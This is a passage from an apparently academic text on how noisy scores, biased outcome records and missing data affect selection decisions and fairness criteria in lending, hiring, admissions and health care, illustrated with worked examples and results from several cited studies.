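They prove that, at a fixed selection rate, the share of selected people who exceed any given standard of quality is at least as high with less noise as with more. The result holds for any distribution of true values and errors, even if the two are correlated. More noise lowers the chance of selection for people above a certain true value and raises it for people below that value. Because the number of places is fixed, some places move from better candidates to worse ones. A loan's expected effect on the borrower rises with the true score,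 so more noise of this kind can't raise the outcome curve at any selection rate.

At a fixed threshold, noise also changes how many people the institution selects. If true values and errors are normally distributed and independent, the selection rate is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - \eta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma_E^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of true values, $\eta$ is the threshold, $\sigma_E$ is the standard deviation of the error, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As the error grows, the fraction in brackets shrinks towards zero and the selection rate moves towards one half. A demanding threshold then admits more people, and a lenient one admits fewer.

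More noise can raise the average true score of the people selected. With independent normal errors, Lu and Smits find that this happens only if the institution would select more than about 80 per cent of people if scores had no noise. Suppose true scores average 600 with a standard deviation of 40, and a college admits everyone above 549, which is 90 per cent of applicants. If random error with a standard deviation of 46 points is added to the scores, the college admits 80 per cent, and the average true score of those admitted rises from 607.8 to 609.2. Many of the people it now turns away have true scores just above the threshold, so admitting them had lowered the average.

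The higher average doesn't mean the college selects better. Lu and Smits weight each wrong decision by how far the person's true value is from the threshold, and the total loss never falls as noise increases. In the college example, the total amount by which admitted students exceed the threshold falls by 9 per cent.

Without a fairness constraint, selection works like a fixed threshold, because the lender accepts everyone whose chance of repayment appears to exceed its break-even point. Requiring equal selection rates works more like fixing the rate if A is small, because B's accurate scores then largely determine the common rate. Under this criterion, noise in A's scores affects which members of A get loans, but not how many.

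The two kinds of institution also respond differently when the whole pool of applicants changes. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) simulates 100 candidates competing for 10 places while their average quality drifts unnoticed by the institution. Choosing the ten highest-scoring candidates achieved 96 per cent of the quality possible with perfect information, however far the pool drifted. Using a threshold set in advance achieved between 64 and 85 per cent, mostly because some places stayed empty.

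### Trusting and discounting institutions

A *trusting* institution treats noisy scores as true scores. A *discounting* institution knows how noisy each group's scores are and works out the expected true score before it decides. The two institutions make opposite mistakes about the group with noisier scores.

Suppose true scores in both groups average 600 with a standard deviation of 40. The institution measures group B perfectly, but A's scores include independent random error, also with a standard deviation of 40, which gives them a reliability of 0.5. If the institution discounts for this error, it moves each of A's scores halfway back to 600, so a member of A needs a measured score of 680 to reach an expected true score of 640.

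| Threshold | Share of B selected | Share of A selected, trusting institution | Share of A selected, discounting institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 15.9% | 24.0% | 7.9% |
| 560 | 84.1% | 76.0% | 92.1% |

At the demanding threshold, the trusting institution over-selects A because noise spreads out A's scores and puts more of its members at the top. The members of A it selects have an average true score of 637, which is below the institution's threshold, compared with 661 for the members of B it selects. The discounting institution under-selects A because it finds few members of A clearly outstanding. At the lenient threshold, both patterns reverse.

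Over-selection can benefit A. If selection helps or hurts people in proportion to how far their true score is above or below some break-even level, A does better with noisy scores than with accurate ones as long as that level is below about 589. More of its members are selected, and enough of them benefit to make up for the mistakes. If A is small and the institution equalises selection rates by cutting A's rate to 15.9 per cent, A is worse off than without the criterion unless the break-even level is above about 624.

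Economists were the first to study institutions that discount less reliable scores. In 1972, Edmund Phelps proposed that employers estimate a worker's skill by combining a test score with the average for the worker's group, as in Kelley's formula. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, point out that Phelps mostly assumed tests were *more* reliable for Black workers, because he gave both groups the same error variance but gave Black workers a larger variance in skill. High-scoring Black workers would then earn more than white workers with the same score. Aigner and Cain find this assumption unappealing, partly because the SAT had predicted college grades less well for Black students.

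They therefore examine the opposite case, in which tests are less reliable for Black workers. If the groups have the same average skill and employers set each worker's pay equal to their expected skill, both groups still earn the same on average. But Black workers with high scores earn less than white workers with the same scores, and Black workers with low scores earn more.

A hiring threshold removes this balance, because employers don't hire the low scorers who would have gained. Aigner and Cain take this version of the model from the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. In their extreme case, the two groups are equally able, the test is perfect for white workers and useless for Black workers, and employers hire only people with above-average expected skill. Half the white workers get jobs and none of the Black workers do, although employers have no racial preference.

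Noise can also lower a group's pay if employers dislike uncertainty and pay less for workers whose skill they can't predict well. Aigner and Cain doubt this effect is large, because big firms can absorb mistakes, less cautious employers would bid up the wages of undervalued workers, and a large penalty would encourage someone to develop a better test. They conclude that these theories probably don't explain most labour-market discrimination and consider the threshold model more relevant to college admissions.

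### Loans to group A under each kind of lender

In the constructed example, mixing up files doesn't widen the spread of A's scores. A trusting lender therefore makes the same number of loans as with accurate scores, which is 30 per cent of A without a criterion, 60 per cent under equal selection rates and 50.4 per cent under equal true positive rates. The group's average gains are lower because some of the loans go to different people:

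$$\begin{aligned}
\text{unconstrained selection:}\quad & 0.1 \times 29.10 + 0.2 \times 15.60 = 6.0\\
\text{equal selection rates:}\quad & 6.03 - 0.2 \times 4.65 - 0.1 \times 31.65 = 1.9\\
\text{equal true positive rates:}\quad & 6.03 - 0.2 \times 4.65 - 0.0036 \times 31.65 = 5.0
\end{aligned}$$

Both criteria cause relative harm. Unconstrained selection happens to put A's threshold at the peak of the noisy outcome curve, so moving that threshold cannot improve A's outcome. This holds whatever A's share of applicants is.

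Equal selection rates already caused relative harm when scores were accurate, and noise increases the loss from 2.3 to 4.1 points. Equal true positive rates left A 1.4 points better off with accurate scores but leave it 1.0 points worse off with noisy ones. If the bureau replaces a share $\nu$ of the scores, the criterion's original advantage shrinks to $(1-\nu) \times 1.365$, and the additional 20.4 per cent of A who get loans lose $\nu \times 0.204 \times 22.9$ through random selection. The loss exceeds the remaining advantage once $\nu$ passes about 0.23. The lender believes it reaches 72 per cent of the good borrowers in both groups, but it reaches only 63 per cent in A.

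The discounting lender knows that even people in A with the top score repay only 79.6 per cent of the time, just below the 80 per cent it needs. Without a fairness criterion, it therefore refuses everyone in A, and the group's average change is 0.

Under equal selection rates, the lender compares the next person in each group as before. At rates between 0.5 and 0.6, the next person in A appears to score 2, and a loan to someone with that apparent score loses 1.37 on average. The weighted sum is positive, $0.1 \times (-1.37) + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.088$, so the lender again raises the rate to 60 per cent, and A gains 1.9 points.

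Under equal true positive rates, the lender must accept enough people who will repay to make up 40.68 per cent of group A. Accepting everyone who appears to score 3 or more provides 35.6 per cent. The other 5.1 per cent must come from people who appear to score 2. Of these, 52.6 per cent repay, so the lender accepts another 9.7 per cent of A. The average gain is 2.0 points.

Both criteria therefore help A if the lender discounts, although A gains only a third as much as it did from the trusting lender without a criterion. The table shows how the results change with the amount of noise. Equal selection rates have only one column because both lenders accept 60 per cent of A under that criterion.

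| Share of A's scores replaced | Unconstrained, trusting | Unconstrained, discounting | Equal selection rates, either lender | Equal true positive rates, trusting | Equal true positive rates, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +14.6 | +14.6 | +12.4 | +16.0 | +16.0 |
| 20% | +10.3 | +4.6 | +7.2 | +10.5 | +8.8 |
| 40% | +6.0 | 0 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +2.0 |
| 60% | +1.7 | 0 | −3.3 | −0.5 | −4.4 |

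Even when the lender discounts, more noise can weaken the case for a criterion as well as strengthen it. The lender stops lending to people who appear to score 4 once the bureau has replaced about 18 per cent of the scores, and to people who appear to score 5 at about 39 per cent. Equal selection rates do better for A than no criterion when the share of replaced scores is between 18 and 34 per cent or between 39 and 47 per cent. Each range starts when the lender stops lending at another score, and ends because further noise makes loans to A less beneficial. Above 47 per cent, equal selection rates cause active harm, and A does better when the lender refuses everyone.

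The criterion works best with a discounting lender if A makes up a larger share of applicants. With 40 per cent of scores replaced, the lender selects 30 per cent of each group when A makes up between about 25 and 70 per cent of applicants. A then gains 6.0 points, the most possible with these scores, but the lender halves B's selection rate.

A lender that isn't allowed to use race can't discount each racial group's scores differently, so it has to treat scores as the trusting lender does. Other lenders may have little reason to look for the noise, since in the example discounting raises profit only from 26.3 to 27.0 per 100 applicants.

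### When equal selection rates improve the quality of those selected

Requiring equal selection rates across groups can lead an institution that takes scores at face value to choose better candidates. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues prove this in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* for the case where the institution fills a fixed number of places and measures one group more noisily than the other. They call this institution "group-oblivious" and one that discounts noisier scores "Bayesian-optimal".

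The simplest case assumes that both groups have the same normal distribution of true quality and that the errors average zero. If the institution selects fewer than half of the candidates, it selects the group with noisier scores at a higher rate when it takes scores at face value, and at a lower rate when it discounts them for noise. If it selects more than half, the pattern reverses.

The example with an average true score of 600 has 1,000 candidates, half from each group, competing for 100 places. Under the four-fifths rule, an American hiring guideline, the lower selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the higher one.

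| Selection rule | Places for A (noisy scores) | Places for B | Average true score of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting, no criterion | 69 | 31 | 655.6 |
| Trusting, four-fifths rule | 56 | 44 | 659.0 |
| Equal selection rates | 50 | 50 | 659.9 |
| Discounting, no criterion | 31 | 69 | 661.3 |

The proof relies on average quality being a concave function of how the institution splits places between the groups, with its peak at the discounting institution's choice. Equal selection rates always lie between that choice and the trusting institution's choice, so equalising the rates moves a trusting institution towards the peak. In this simplest case, equal selection rates raise quality at every overall selection rate except one half, where they change nothing. Near-equal rates, such as those under the four-fifths rule, raise quality or leave it unchanged.

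A discounting institution is already at the peak, so a criterion can't raise expected quality. Emelianov and colleagues show that the loss is limited. If the institution selects at most half of candidates and average quality isn't negative, the ratio of the best possible quality to the quality under equal selection rates is at most

$$1 + \frac{p_A(\nu - 1)}{p_A + (1-p_A)\,\nu},$$

where $p_A$ is the noisier group's share of candidates and $\nu$ here is the ratio of the standard deviations of the two groups' measured scores. If A makes up a tenth of candidates and its measured scores are 1.41 times as spread out as B's, as in the example, the loss is at most about 3 per cent.

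These results concern the quality of the people selected, which benefits the institution, but the effect on the noisier group can be the opposite. In the table, equal selection rates raise a trusting institution's average quality by taking 19 places away from A. If the places are scholarships that help everyone who gets one, A loses. If selection can also hurt people, as a loan can, A gains from fewer places only if the break-even true score is above about 633. With a discounting institution, equal selection rates give A 19 more places and slightly lower that average.

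The general result also covers cases where the groups differ in average quality or where one group's scores are too low. Equal selection rates still help a trusting institution when it selects a small enough or large enough share of candidates, provided the group with the more widely spread scores has the less widely spread expected true scores. At some selection rates in between, equal rates lower quality. Suppose A's scores are 10 points too low as well as noisy. When the trusting institution selects about 27 per cent of candidates, the 10-point error and the extra spread cancel out, so it already selects both groups at the same rate. Slightly above 27 per cent, it selects fewer members of A than of B. A discounting institution would also do this, so equalising the rates can move the trusting institution away from the best choice.

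The lending example differs from the simplest case because A's true scores are lower on average. The trusting lender therefore selects fewer members of A rather than more, and requiring equal selection rates reduces both its profit and A's average outcome.

In simulations where true quality wasn't normally distributed, Emelianov and colleagues found that equal selection rates sometimes lowered the quality of the candidates a trusting institution selected, but never by more than 0.1 per cent. The largest gain was 60 per cent.

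Many employers draw up a shortlist and then assess candidates more carefully. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models this with a first stage that uses noisy scores and a second that reveals true quality. Equal selection rates on the shortlist improve the final choice if the shortlist is only slightly longer than the number of places, or if it is very long. In between, they can reduce quality, but by much less than they raise it at other lengths. A likely reason is that the employer risks little by inviting a candidate with a noisy score, who can still be turned away after the interview. The model takes each candidate's quality as given. Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022) address this limitation in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* by letting candidates respond to the selection rule.

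Candidates can also apply to more than one institution. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, study colleges whose scores for the same student agree more closely in one group than in another. Students in the group with less agreement are less likely to end up without a place, even if every college ranks both groups equally well overall, because those who score low at one college have an independent chance at the next. A group whose errors differ between institutions may therefore do better than one whose errors are the same at all of them. For example, if every lender buys the same noisy credit score, a good borrower whose score is too low by chance has no independent chance at another lender.

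### Evidence from job applications

Researchers can rarely observe an applicant's true quality, so they have little direct evidence on whether employers judge some groups with more random error. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, looked for indirect evidence by sending 36,880 fictitious applications from new college graduates to 9,220 American job advertisements, four to each, in 2016 and 2017. They randomly assigned each applicant's qualifications and a name that suggested the applicant's gender and whether they were Black, Hispanic or white, then recorded whether the employer responded with interest.

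They assume that employers judge minority applicants less accurately from subjective impressions, but judge all groups equally accurately from tests and verifiable credentials. If so, callback gaps should be larger in jobs where employers have to rely on subjective impressions. In management jobs, Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points, or 28 per cent, below white men's. In office and administrative jobs, the gap was 1.7 points.

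Jobs differ in many ways, so Braun and colleagues put more weight on the randomly assigned credentials. An internship in sales and client interaction, or a combination of programming and data-analysis skills, raised callbacks overall. In jobs with clearer hiring criteria, these credentials narrowed the callback gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 and 3.7 percentage points, respectively. The gap in those jobs was only about 2 points, so the estimates, though imprecise, imply that it closed. In jobs that depended more on judgement, the same credentials didn't measurably narrow the gap.

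This pattern fits the idea that verifiable information makes up for noisy judgement, but not every result does. Study abroad also raised callbacks but did not narrow the gap in either kind of job. Braun and colleagues suggest that studying abroad may indicate family wealth rather than ability. After they adjusted for testing six credentials, the difference between the two kinds of job remained statistically significant for the internship but not for the programming skills.

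The comparison across occupations is weaker still. It covers 175 occupations, but a few common ones dominate, and the data provide only about as much statistical information as 11 independent occupations would. A test that allows for this gave a p-value of 0.15, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. The p-value fell to 0.036 when the researchers also accounted for pay, education and the preparation each job requires.

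Noise can explain the lower callback rates for minority applicants only if employers discount uncertain assessments. Employers responded to about 15 per cent of applications, which implies a demanding threshold, so if they had taken noisy impressions of minority applicants at face value, they would have called back too many of them. In the model, employers do discount an uncertain overall assessment, but they don't shift weight from their impressions to credentials for the applicants they judge less accurately. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that if they did, the predicted pattern could weaken or reverse.

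The experiment can't separate noise from systematic undervaluation. An employer who underrated minority applicants would also call fewer of them, and a strong credential might correct that belief. The researchers assumed rather than measured the difference in noise, and they observed neither job offers nor later performance.

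## Errors in the recorded outcomes

A lender learns what each score means from its records of past loans. If those records understate how often members of group A repaid, a model fitted to the records will underrate every new applicant from A.

Collecting more files of the same kind does not help, because they contain the same error. A lender that refuses these applicants never sees them repay, as Liao and Naghizadeh point out, so the mistake can last.

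Random errors that affect all groups alike tend to do less damage than errors that affect only one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that segmentation models, which mark regions of an image, tolerate random mistakes in their training data but are sensitive to even modest errors tied to one group.

### Why two criteria still hold

Liao and Naghizadeh suppose that the records show only a share $k$ of the target group's successes and list the rest as failures, so the lender estimates a success probability of $k\rho(x)$ instead of $\rho(x)$. If the lender meets a fairness criterion on these records, the criterion may still fail in reality, depending on which statistic it uses.

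As explained earlier, equal selection rates still hold because they don't depend on who repays.

Equal true positive rates hold because the error removes the same fraction of repayers at every score, so $k$ cancels:

$$\frac{\sum_{x \ge \theta_A} \pi_A(x)\,k\,\rho(x)}{\sum_x \pi_A(x)\,k\,\rho(x)} = \mathrm{TPR}_A,$$

where $\theta_A$ is the threshold for group A.

The criterion of equal false positive rates depends on the scores of people who would default. When the records list repaid loans as defaults, they count good borrowers as defaulters, and these borrowers mostly have higher scores than real defaulters. In the constructed example with five score levels, suppose the records list a fifth of A's repaid loans as defaults, and the lender accepts everyone in A with a score of 3 or more. The true positive rate is 71.7 per cent in both the records and reality, but the false positive rate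 is 32.1 per cent in the records and 21.8 per cent in reality. A lender that equalised the recorded false positive rates would be stricter with A than the criterion requires.

Both thresholds rise under all three criteria. Under equal selection rates, the lender's best thresholds satisfy

$$g_A\,k\,\rho(\theta_A) + g_B\,\rho(\theta_B) = \frac{u_-}{u_+ + u_-}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. When $k$ falls below one, the left-hand side falls, so at least one threshold must rise to restore equality. The other threshold rises with it because the selection rates must stay equal.

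Under equal true positive rates, the condition is

$$\frac{g_A\,\alpha_A}{\rho(\theta_A)} + \frac{g_B\,\alpha_B}{\rho(\theta_B)} = \frac{u_+ + u_-}{u_-}\,\bigl(g_A\,k\,\alpha_A + g_B\,\alpha_B\bigr),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the share of group $j$ that would repay. The error now lowers the right-hand side. To lower the left-hand side as well, the lender must raise $\rho(\theta_A)$ and $\rho(\theta_B)$, which means higher thresholds. If few enough members of A would repay, a small error raises A's threshold more under equal selection rates than under equal true positive rates.

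Group B therefore loses loans because of errors in A's records, which doesn't happen under unconstrained selection. *GFLC* (2025), which proposes a method for correcting labels, cites similar experimental evidence that enforcing equal rates on faulty records can make a model less accurate for groups whose records are correct.

The lender's true profit falls or stays the same under either equal selection rates or equal true positive rates. The thresholds it chooses would also have met the criterion with accurate records, so it would have chosen them then if they were more profitable. Under equal false positive rates, profit can rise or fall, because the new thresholds would not have met the criterion with accurate records.

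### Losing places while the criterion holds

The table shows what happens in the constructed example as the error grows. Group A again makes up a tenth of applicants, and the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The errors affect only old records, so new borrowers who repay still see their credit scores rise.

| Share of A's repaid loans recorded as defaults | Unconstrained: rate in A, change in A | Equal selection rates: rate in A and B, change in A | Equal true positive rates: rate in A, rate in B, change in A |
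|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30, +14.6 | 0.60, +12.4 | 0.504, 0.600, +16.0 |
| 20% | 0, 0 | 0.60, +12.4 | 0.500, 0.597, +16.1 |
| 40% | 0, 0 | 0.50, +16.1 | 0.500, 0.597, +16.1 |
| 60% | 0, 0 | 0.30, +14.6 | 0.300, 0.379, +14.6 |
| 80% | 0, 0 | 0.30, +14.6 | 0.241, 0.300, +12.2 |

Without a fairness criterion, a fairly small error leads the lender to refuse everyone in A. The lender stops accepting people with a score of 4 once about 6 per cent of repayments go unrecorded, and people with a score of 5 once about 16 per cent do. Both criteria prevent this, because the lender can't refuse everyone in A without also refusing everyone in B.

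Both criteria hold exactly in every row, so a regulator who checked only the gap between the groups would find nothing wrong, even though A loses many of its loans. Under equal selection rates, the share of A that gets loans falls from 60 to 30 per cent. Under equal true positive rates, it falls from 50.4 to 24.1 per cent, and the share of good borrowers in each group who get loans falls from 72 to 38 per cent.

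Accepting fewer applicants from A doesn't always harm the group. With accurate records, requiring equal selection rates leads the lender to accept more of A than is best for the group, so a moderate error raises A's average gain from 12.4 to 16.1 points by reducing acceptances. Under equal true positive rates, the largest error lowers the average gain from 16.0 to 12.2 points. In every row with an error, both criteria leave A better off than unconstrained selection does.

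### Tests on credit and income data

Liao and Naghizadeh tested their results on the 2003 credit scores, often called the FICO data, and treated the recorded repayment rates as the truth. They compared Black borrowers, who made up 12 per cent of the population, with white borrowers. About 34 per cent of the Black group and 76 per cent of the white group would repay. They multiplied the Black group's repayment probabilities by $k$, had a lender choose its thresholds using the altered data, and applied those thresholds to the original data. The lender could miss exact equality between the groups by up to 0.01.

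Equal selection rates and equal true positive rates still held. The gap in false positive rates grew to about 0.04, more than four times its level without the error. Selection without a fairness criterion excluded the Black group entirely at error rates that Liao and Naghizadeh call relatively low. Every criterion they tried prevented this.

If a default costs a lender ten times what a repaid loan earns, the lender needs a repayment probability of about 91 per cent to approve a loan. Even if the best borrowers in a group always repaid, the lender would refuse them all once the records listed more than one in eleven of their repayments as defaults.

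Liao and Naghizadeh ran two further tests, using the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, and German credit records. The target groups were women and people under 30. They trained models for accuracy rather than profit, changed some of the training outcomes, and measured violations on unchanged test data. They also tried the opposite error, in which the records list some of the comparison group's failures as successes.

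That error leaves the distribution of scores among B's recorded failures unchanged but mixes people who would fail into its recorded successes. In theory, equal false positive rates should therefore still hold, but equal true positive rates should not. Equal selection rates should hold under both errors. The table shows how fast each criterion's violation grew as the error increased, measured by the slope of a fitted straight line. Equalised odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

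| Records changed | Data | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's successes to failures | Adult | −0.007 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| A's successes to failures | German | −0.015 | 0.068 | 0.187 | 0.131 |
| B's failures to successes | Adult | 0.001 | 0.544 | 0.028 | 0.575 |
| B's failures to successes | German | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.166 |
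| Both | Adult | 0.004 | 0.572 | 0.101 | 0.556 |
| Both | German | 0.027 | 0.144 | 0.350 | 0.315 |

The results mostly fit the theory. The main exception is in the German data, where overstating B's successes in the records barely affected equal true positive rates. Liao and Naghizadeh explain that few people over 30 in that data were bad risks, so there were few outcomes to change. The true positive rates were also already 92 and 85 per cent, so they could not rise much.

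In some of these tests, models that met a fairness criterion were more accurate on the true outcomes than unconstrained models, because the constraint kept them from fitting the false records too closely. But the original data may also contain errors that these experiments can't detect.

### Mismeasured features

The guarantees generally fail when the error is in the scores. Liao and Naghizadeh consider errors that make members of A with a given score look less likely to succeed than they are. Such errors usually distort the distribution of scores among successes, failures or both. A lender that equalises the recorded true positive rates still equalises the actual ones if the distribution among successes is unaffected. The same applies to false positive rates if the distribution among failures is unaffected. Otherwise the actual rates will usually be unequal.

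An error of this kind can also lower A's threshold. Liao and Naghizadeh found this in a simulation where the lender underestimated the average score of A's good borrowers. Group B made up 80 per cent of applicants and A the other 20 per cent. Good borrowers made up 80 per cent of B and 30 per cent of A. In both groups, good borrowers had scores around 70 and bad ones around 50, with a standard deviation of 10. A default again cost ten times what a repaid loan earned.

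With accurate data, their equations give both groups a threshold of 67.3 under equal true positive rates. If the lender thinks A's good borrowers average 63 when they really average 70, it sets A's threshold 7 points below B's, at 64.1 compared with 71.1. The lender believes it accepts 46 per cent of good borrowers in each group, but it actually accepts 72 per cent in A. If the error is 16 points, A's good and bad borrowers look so similar that lending to A seems very costly, and A's threshold rises to 69.7.

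In the simulation, equal true positive rates were more sensitive to the error than equal selection rates, the reverse of the result for wrong outcome records. False positive rates stayed equal because the error didn't affect bad borrowers' scores.

Liao and Naghizadeh give scores that are uniformly too low as an example of an error that makes people look less likely to succeed. This is right for a lender that takes the repayment rate for each score from another source, like the lender in Liu and colleagues' proposition, but wrong for one that estimates A's repayment rates from the mismeasured scores. If every old score in A is 30 points too low, people recorded at 610 repay as often as people with a true score of 640. The lender then overestimates how often people with a true score of 610 repay, and if it measures new applicants correctly, it sets A's threshold 30 points too low.

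### Recovering the best rule from biased records

A criterion can sometimes undo the damage from wrong records completely. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask when a model that meets equal true positive rates on biased data is also the most accurate model on the true data. They make strong assumptions about the two groups:

- The most accurate rule accepts the same share of each group.
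- Because people's features don't determine their outcomes, this rule is wrong about a share $\eta$ of people, with $\eta$ below one half. The share is the same in both groups and for everyone within them.

Together these assumptions imply that the groups succeed equally often. The records for B are correct. In A, each success has a probability $b_+$ of appearing in the data at all, and each failure a probability $b_-$. The records then list a share $\nu$ of the remaining successes as failures, regardless of people's features. With unlimited data, equal true positive rates recover the best rule if

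$$(1-g_A)(1-2\eta) + g_A\bigl[(1-\eta)\,b_+(1-2\nu) - \eta\,b_-\bigr] > 0$$

and

$$(1-g_A)(1-2\eta) + g_A\bigl[(1-\eta)\,b_- - \eta\,b_+(1-2\nu)\bigr] > 0.$$

Refusing everyone produces fewer recorded errors than the best rule does if the left-hand side of the first condition is negative, and so does accepting everyone if the left-hand side of the second is negative. Both conditions hold for any amount of missing or mislabelled data of this kind if A makes up at most a quarter of the population and $\eta$ is below one third.

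For example, suppose A makes up a tenth of the population, $\eta$ is 0.1, nobody is missing, and half of A's successes are recorded as failures. Of the people in A whom the best rule would accept, 90 per cent succeed, but only 45 per cent are recorded as succeeding, so a model trained for accuracy alone refuses all of A. If the model must have equal true positive rates, it can refuse all of A only by refusing all of B as well, which would add many recorded errors. The left-hand sides of the first and second conditions are $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.71$ and 0.81, so the criterion recovers the best rule.

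Blum and Stangl's proof starts from the fact that the best rule meets the criterion on the biased data, because the error removes successes evenly. They take any other rule that meets the criterion and reduce its mistakes, without changing its true positive rate or adding recorded errors, until it errs only by being too strict or only by being too lenient. The number of recorded errors then changes linearly with the rule's distance from the best rule, so the minimum must be at the best rule or at one of the two extremes, and the conditions rule out the extremes.

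When the records mislabel some of group A's successes as failures but are accurate for group B, equalised odds rules out even a decision rule that makes no mistakes. Some of the people the rule rightly accepts in A are recorded as failures, so its measured false positive rate is above zero in A but zero in B, and equalised odds requires the two rates to be equal.

Blum and Stangl also reject equal selection rates, but their reason applies only when people are missing from the data. If half of A's successes are missing, a rule that accepts half of each group in the full population accepts only a third of A in the data. When the records mislabel outcomes but nobody is missing, the best rule still has equal selection rates. In that case, the same argument shows that requiring equal selection rates recovers the best rule under the first condition with $b_+ = b_- = 1$.

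Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to other data distributions and types of model. The extension requires the most accurate model to satisfy the criterion and to be robust in a sense that Sharma defines. The first requirement is hard to meet when groups really differ. They do differ in the constructed example, where a lender with perfect records would accept 30 per cent of A. When a fifth of A's repayments are misrecorded, requiring equal true positive rates raises the share accepted from zero to 50 per cent, which is more than the lender's best rule would accept. This happens to be the best rate for A, but the theorem concerns accuracy and doesn't guarantee a good result for the group.

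### People whom the records leave out

A lender's records can also be misleading when every entry is correct, because they include no outcomes for people the lender refused. Kallus and Zhou (2018) show in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that a lender can equalise true positive rates among past borrowers and still have unequal rates among all applicants.

Suppose the lender in the constructed example used to accept people in B with a score of 3 or more but required at least a 4 in A. It now wants to equalise true positive rates, which it calculates from its past borrowers. In B, it accepts everyone with a score of 4 or 5, which covers 79.4 per cent of the good borrowers on file. In A, all the good borrowers on file have a score of 4 or 5, so the same cutoff would give a rate of 100 per cent. To equalise the rates, the lender refuses about a third of the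 people in A who score 4.

In the files, the true positive rate is 79.4 per cent in both groups. Among all applicants, it is 72 per cent in B and 37 per cent in A. The lender accepts 23.6 per cent of A, compared with 30 per cent under unconstrained selection, and A's average gain falls from 14.6 to 12.0 points. Because of past discrimination, a criterion that would have helped A causes it relative harm.

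Kallus and Zhou prove that the gap always disadvantages A if good borrowers on file have higher scores than good applicants overall in A, but lower scores in B. This is rare when a lender chooses sensibly, because it then accepts applicants with higher scores in both groups. They also prove a weaker version, in which good borrowers on file have higher scores than good applicants overall in both groups, but the difference is larger in A. At thresholds where this is true, equal rates on file again mean a lower true rate in A.

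They also studied New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model on records of these stops to predict who was not carrying a weapon, and adjusted it so that it wrongly targeted 11 per cent of the innocent people in each racial group in the records. They then estimated how it would perform on the city's population, which is spread across police precincts differently from the people stopped.

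| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, stop records | Innocent people wrongly targeted, city population |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |

The last column is an estimate, because nobody knows what searches of people the police didn't stop would have found. Kallus and Zhou assumed that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resemble everyone else in the other characteristics the model uses, such as the reasons for suspicion. If police stop people who look more suspicious than their neighbours, the true rates could differ from the estimates.

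Missing people matter less if they are missing at random. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this on seven datasets about income, crime, employment, credit and medical images. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some or all of its successes to failures, and tested the models on unaltered data. Changing the outcomes produced more unequal treatment than removing people. It was most harmful when other features revealed group membership, since a model can then learn the false pattern even without being given the group. The models had no fairness criterion, so the study doesn't show which criterion works best against these errors.

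### Health costs in place of health needs

An institution can also record an outcome accurately but choose the wrong one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems used to select patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes were meant for patients with complex health needs, but the software predicted medical costs. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

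The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, care for Black patients cost an average of $35,541 a year, and care for white patients cost $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients, 4.8 compared with 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors as possible reasons.

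Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those who qualified automatically. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5 per cent.

Equal selection rates would have made things worse. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those given automatic places, so they already qualified at a higher rate than white patients. Equalising the rates would have cut their share of places to 11.9 per cent, although they needed many more places than they had. If extra care rarely harms anyone, this would be relative harm. The criterion would still have been met, because it takes no account of need.

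Correcting the cost prediction for race did not make it fair with respect to health either. In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) built a similar score from the hospital data and adjusted it so that patients who differed only in race received the same prediction. The racial gap in chronic illness among patients with the same score narrowed slightly but did not disappear.

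Changing the outcome being predicted had a much larger effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained one model to predict total costs and another to predict chronic illnesses that flared up during the year. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7 per cent under the illness model. The illness model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost model's group.

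Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. That share would have been 18.3 per cent if enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score had been chosen.

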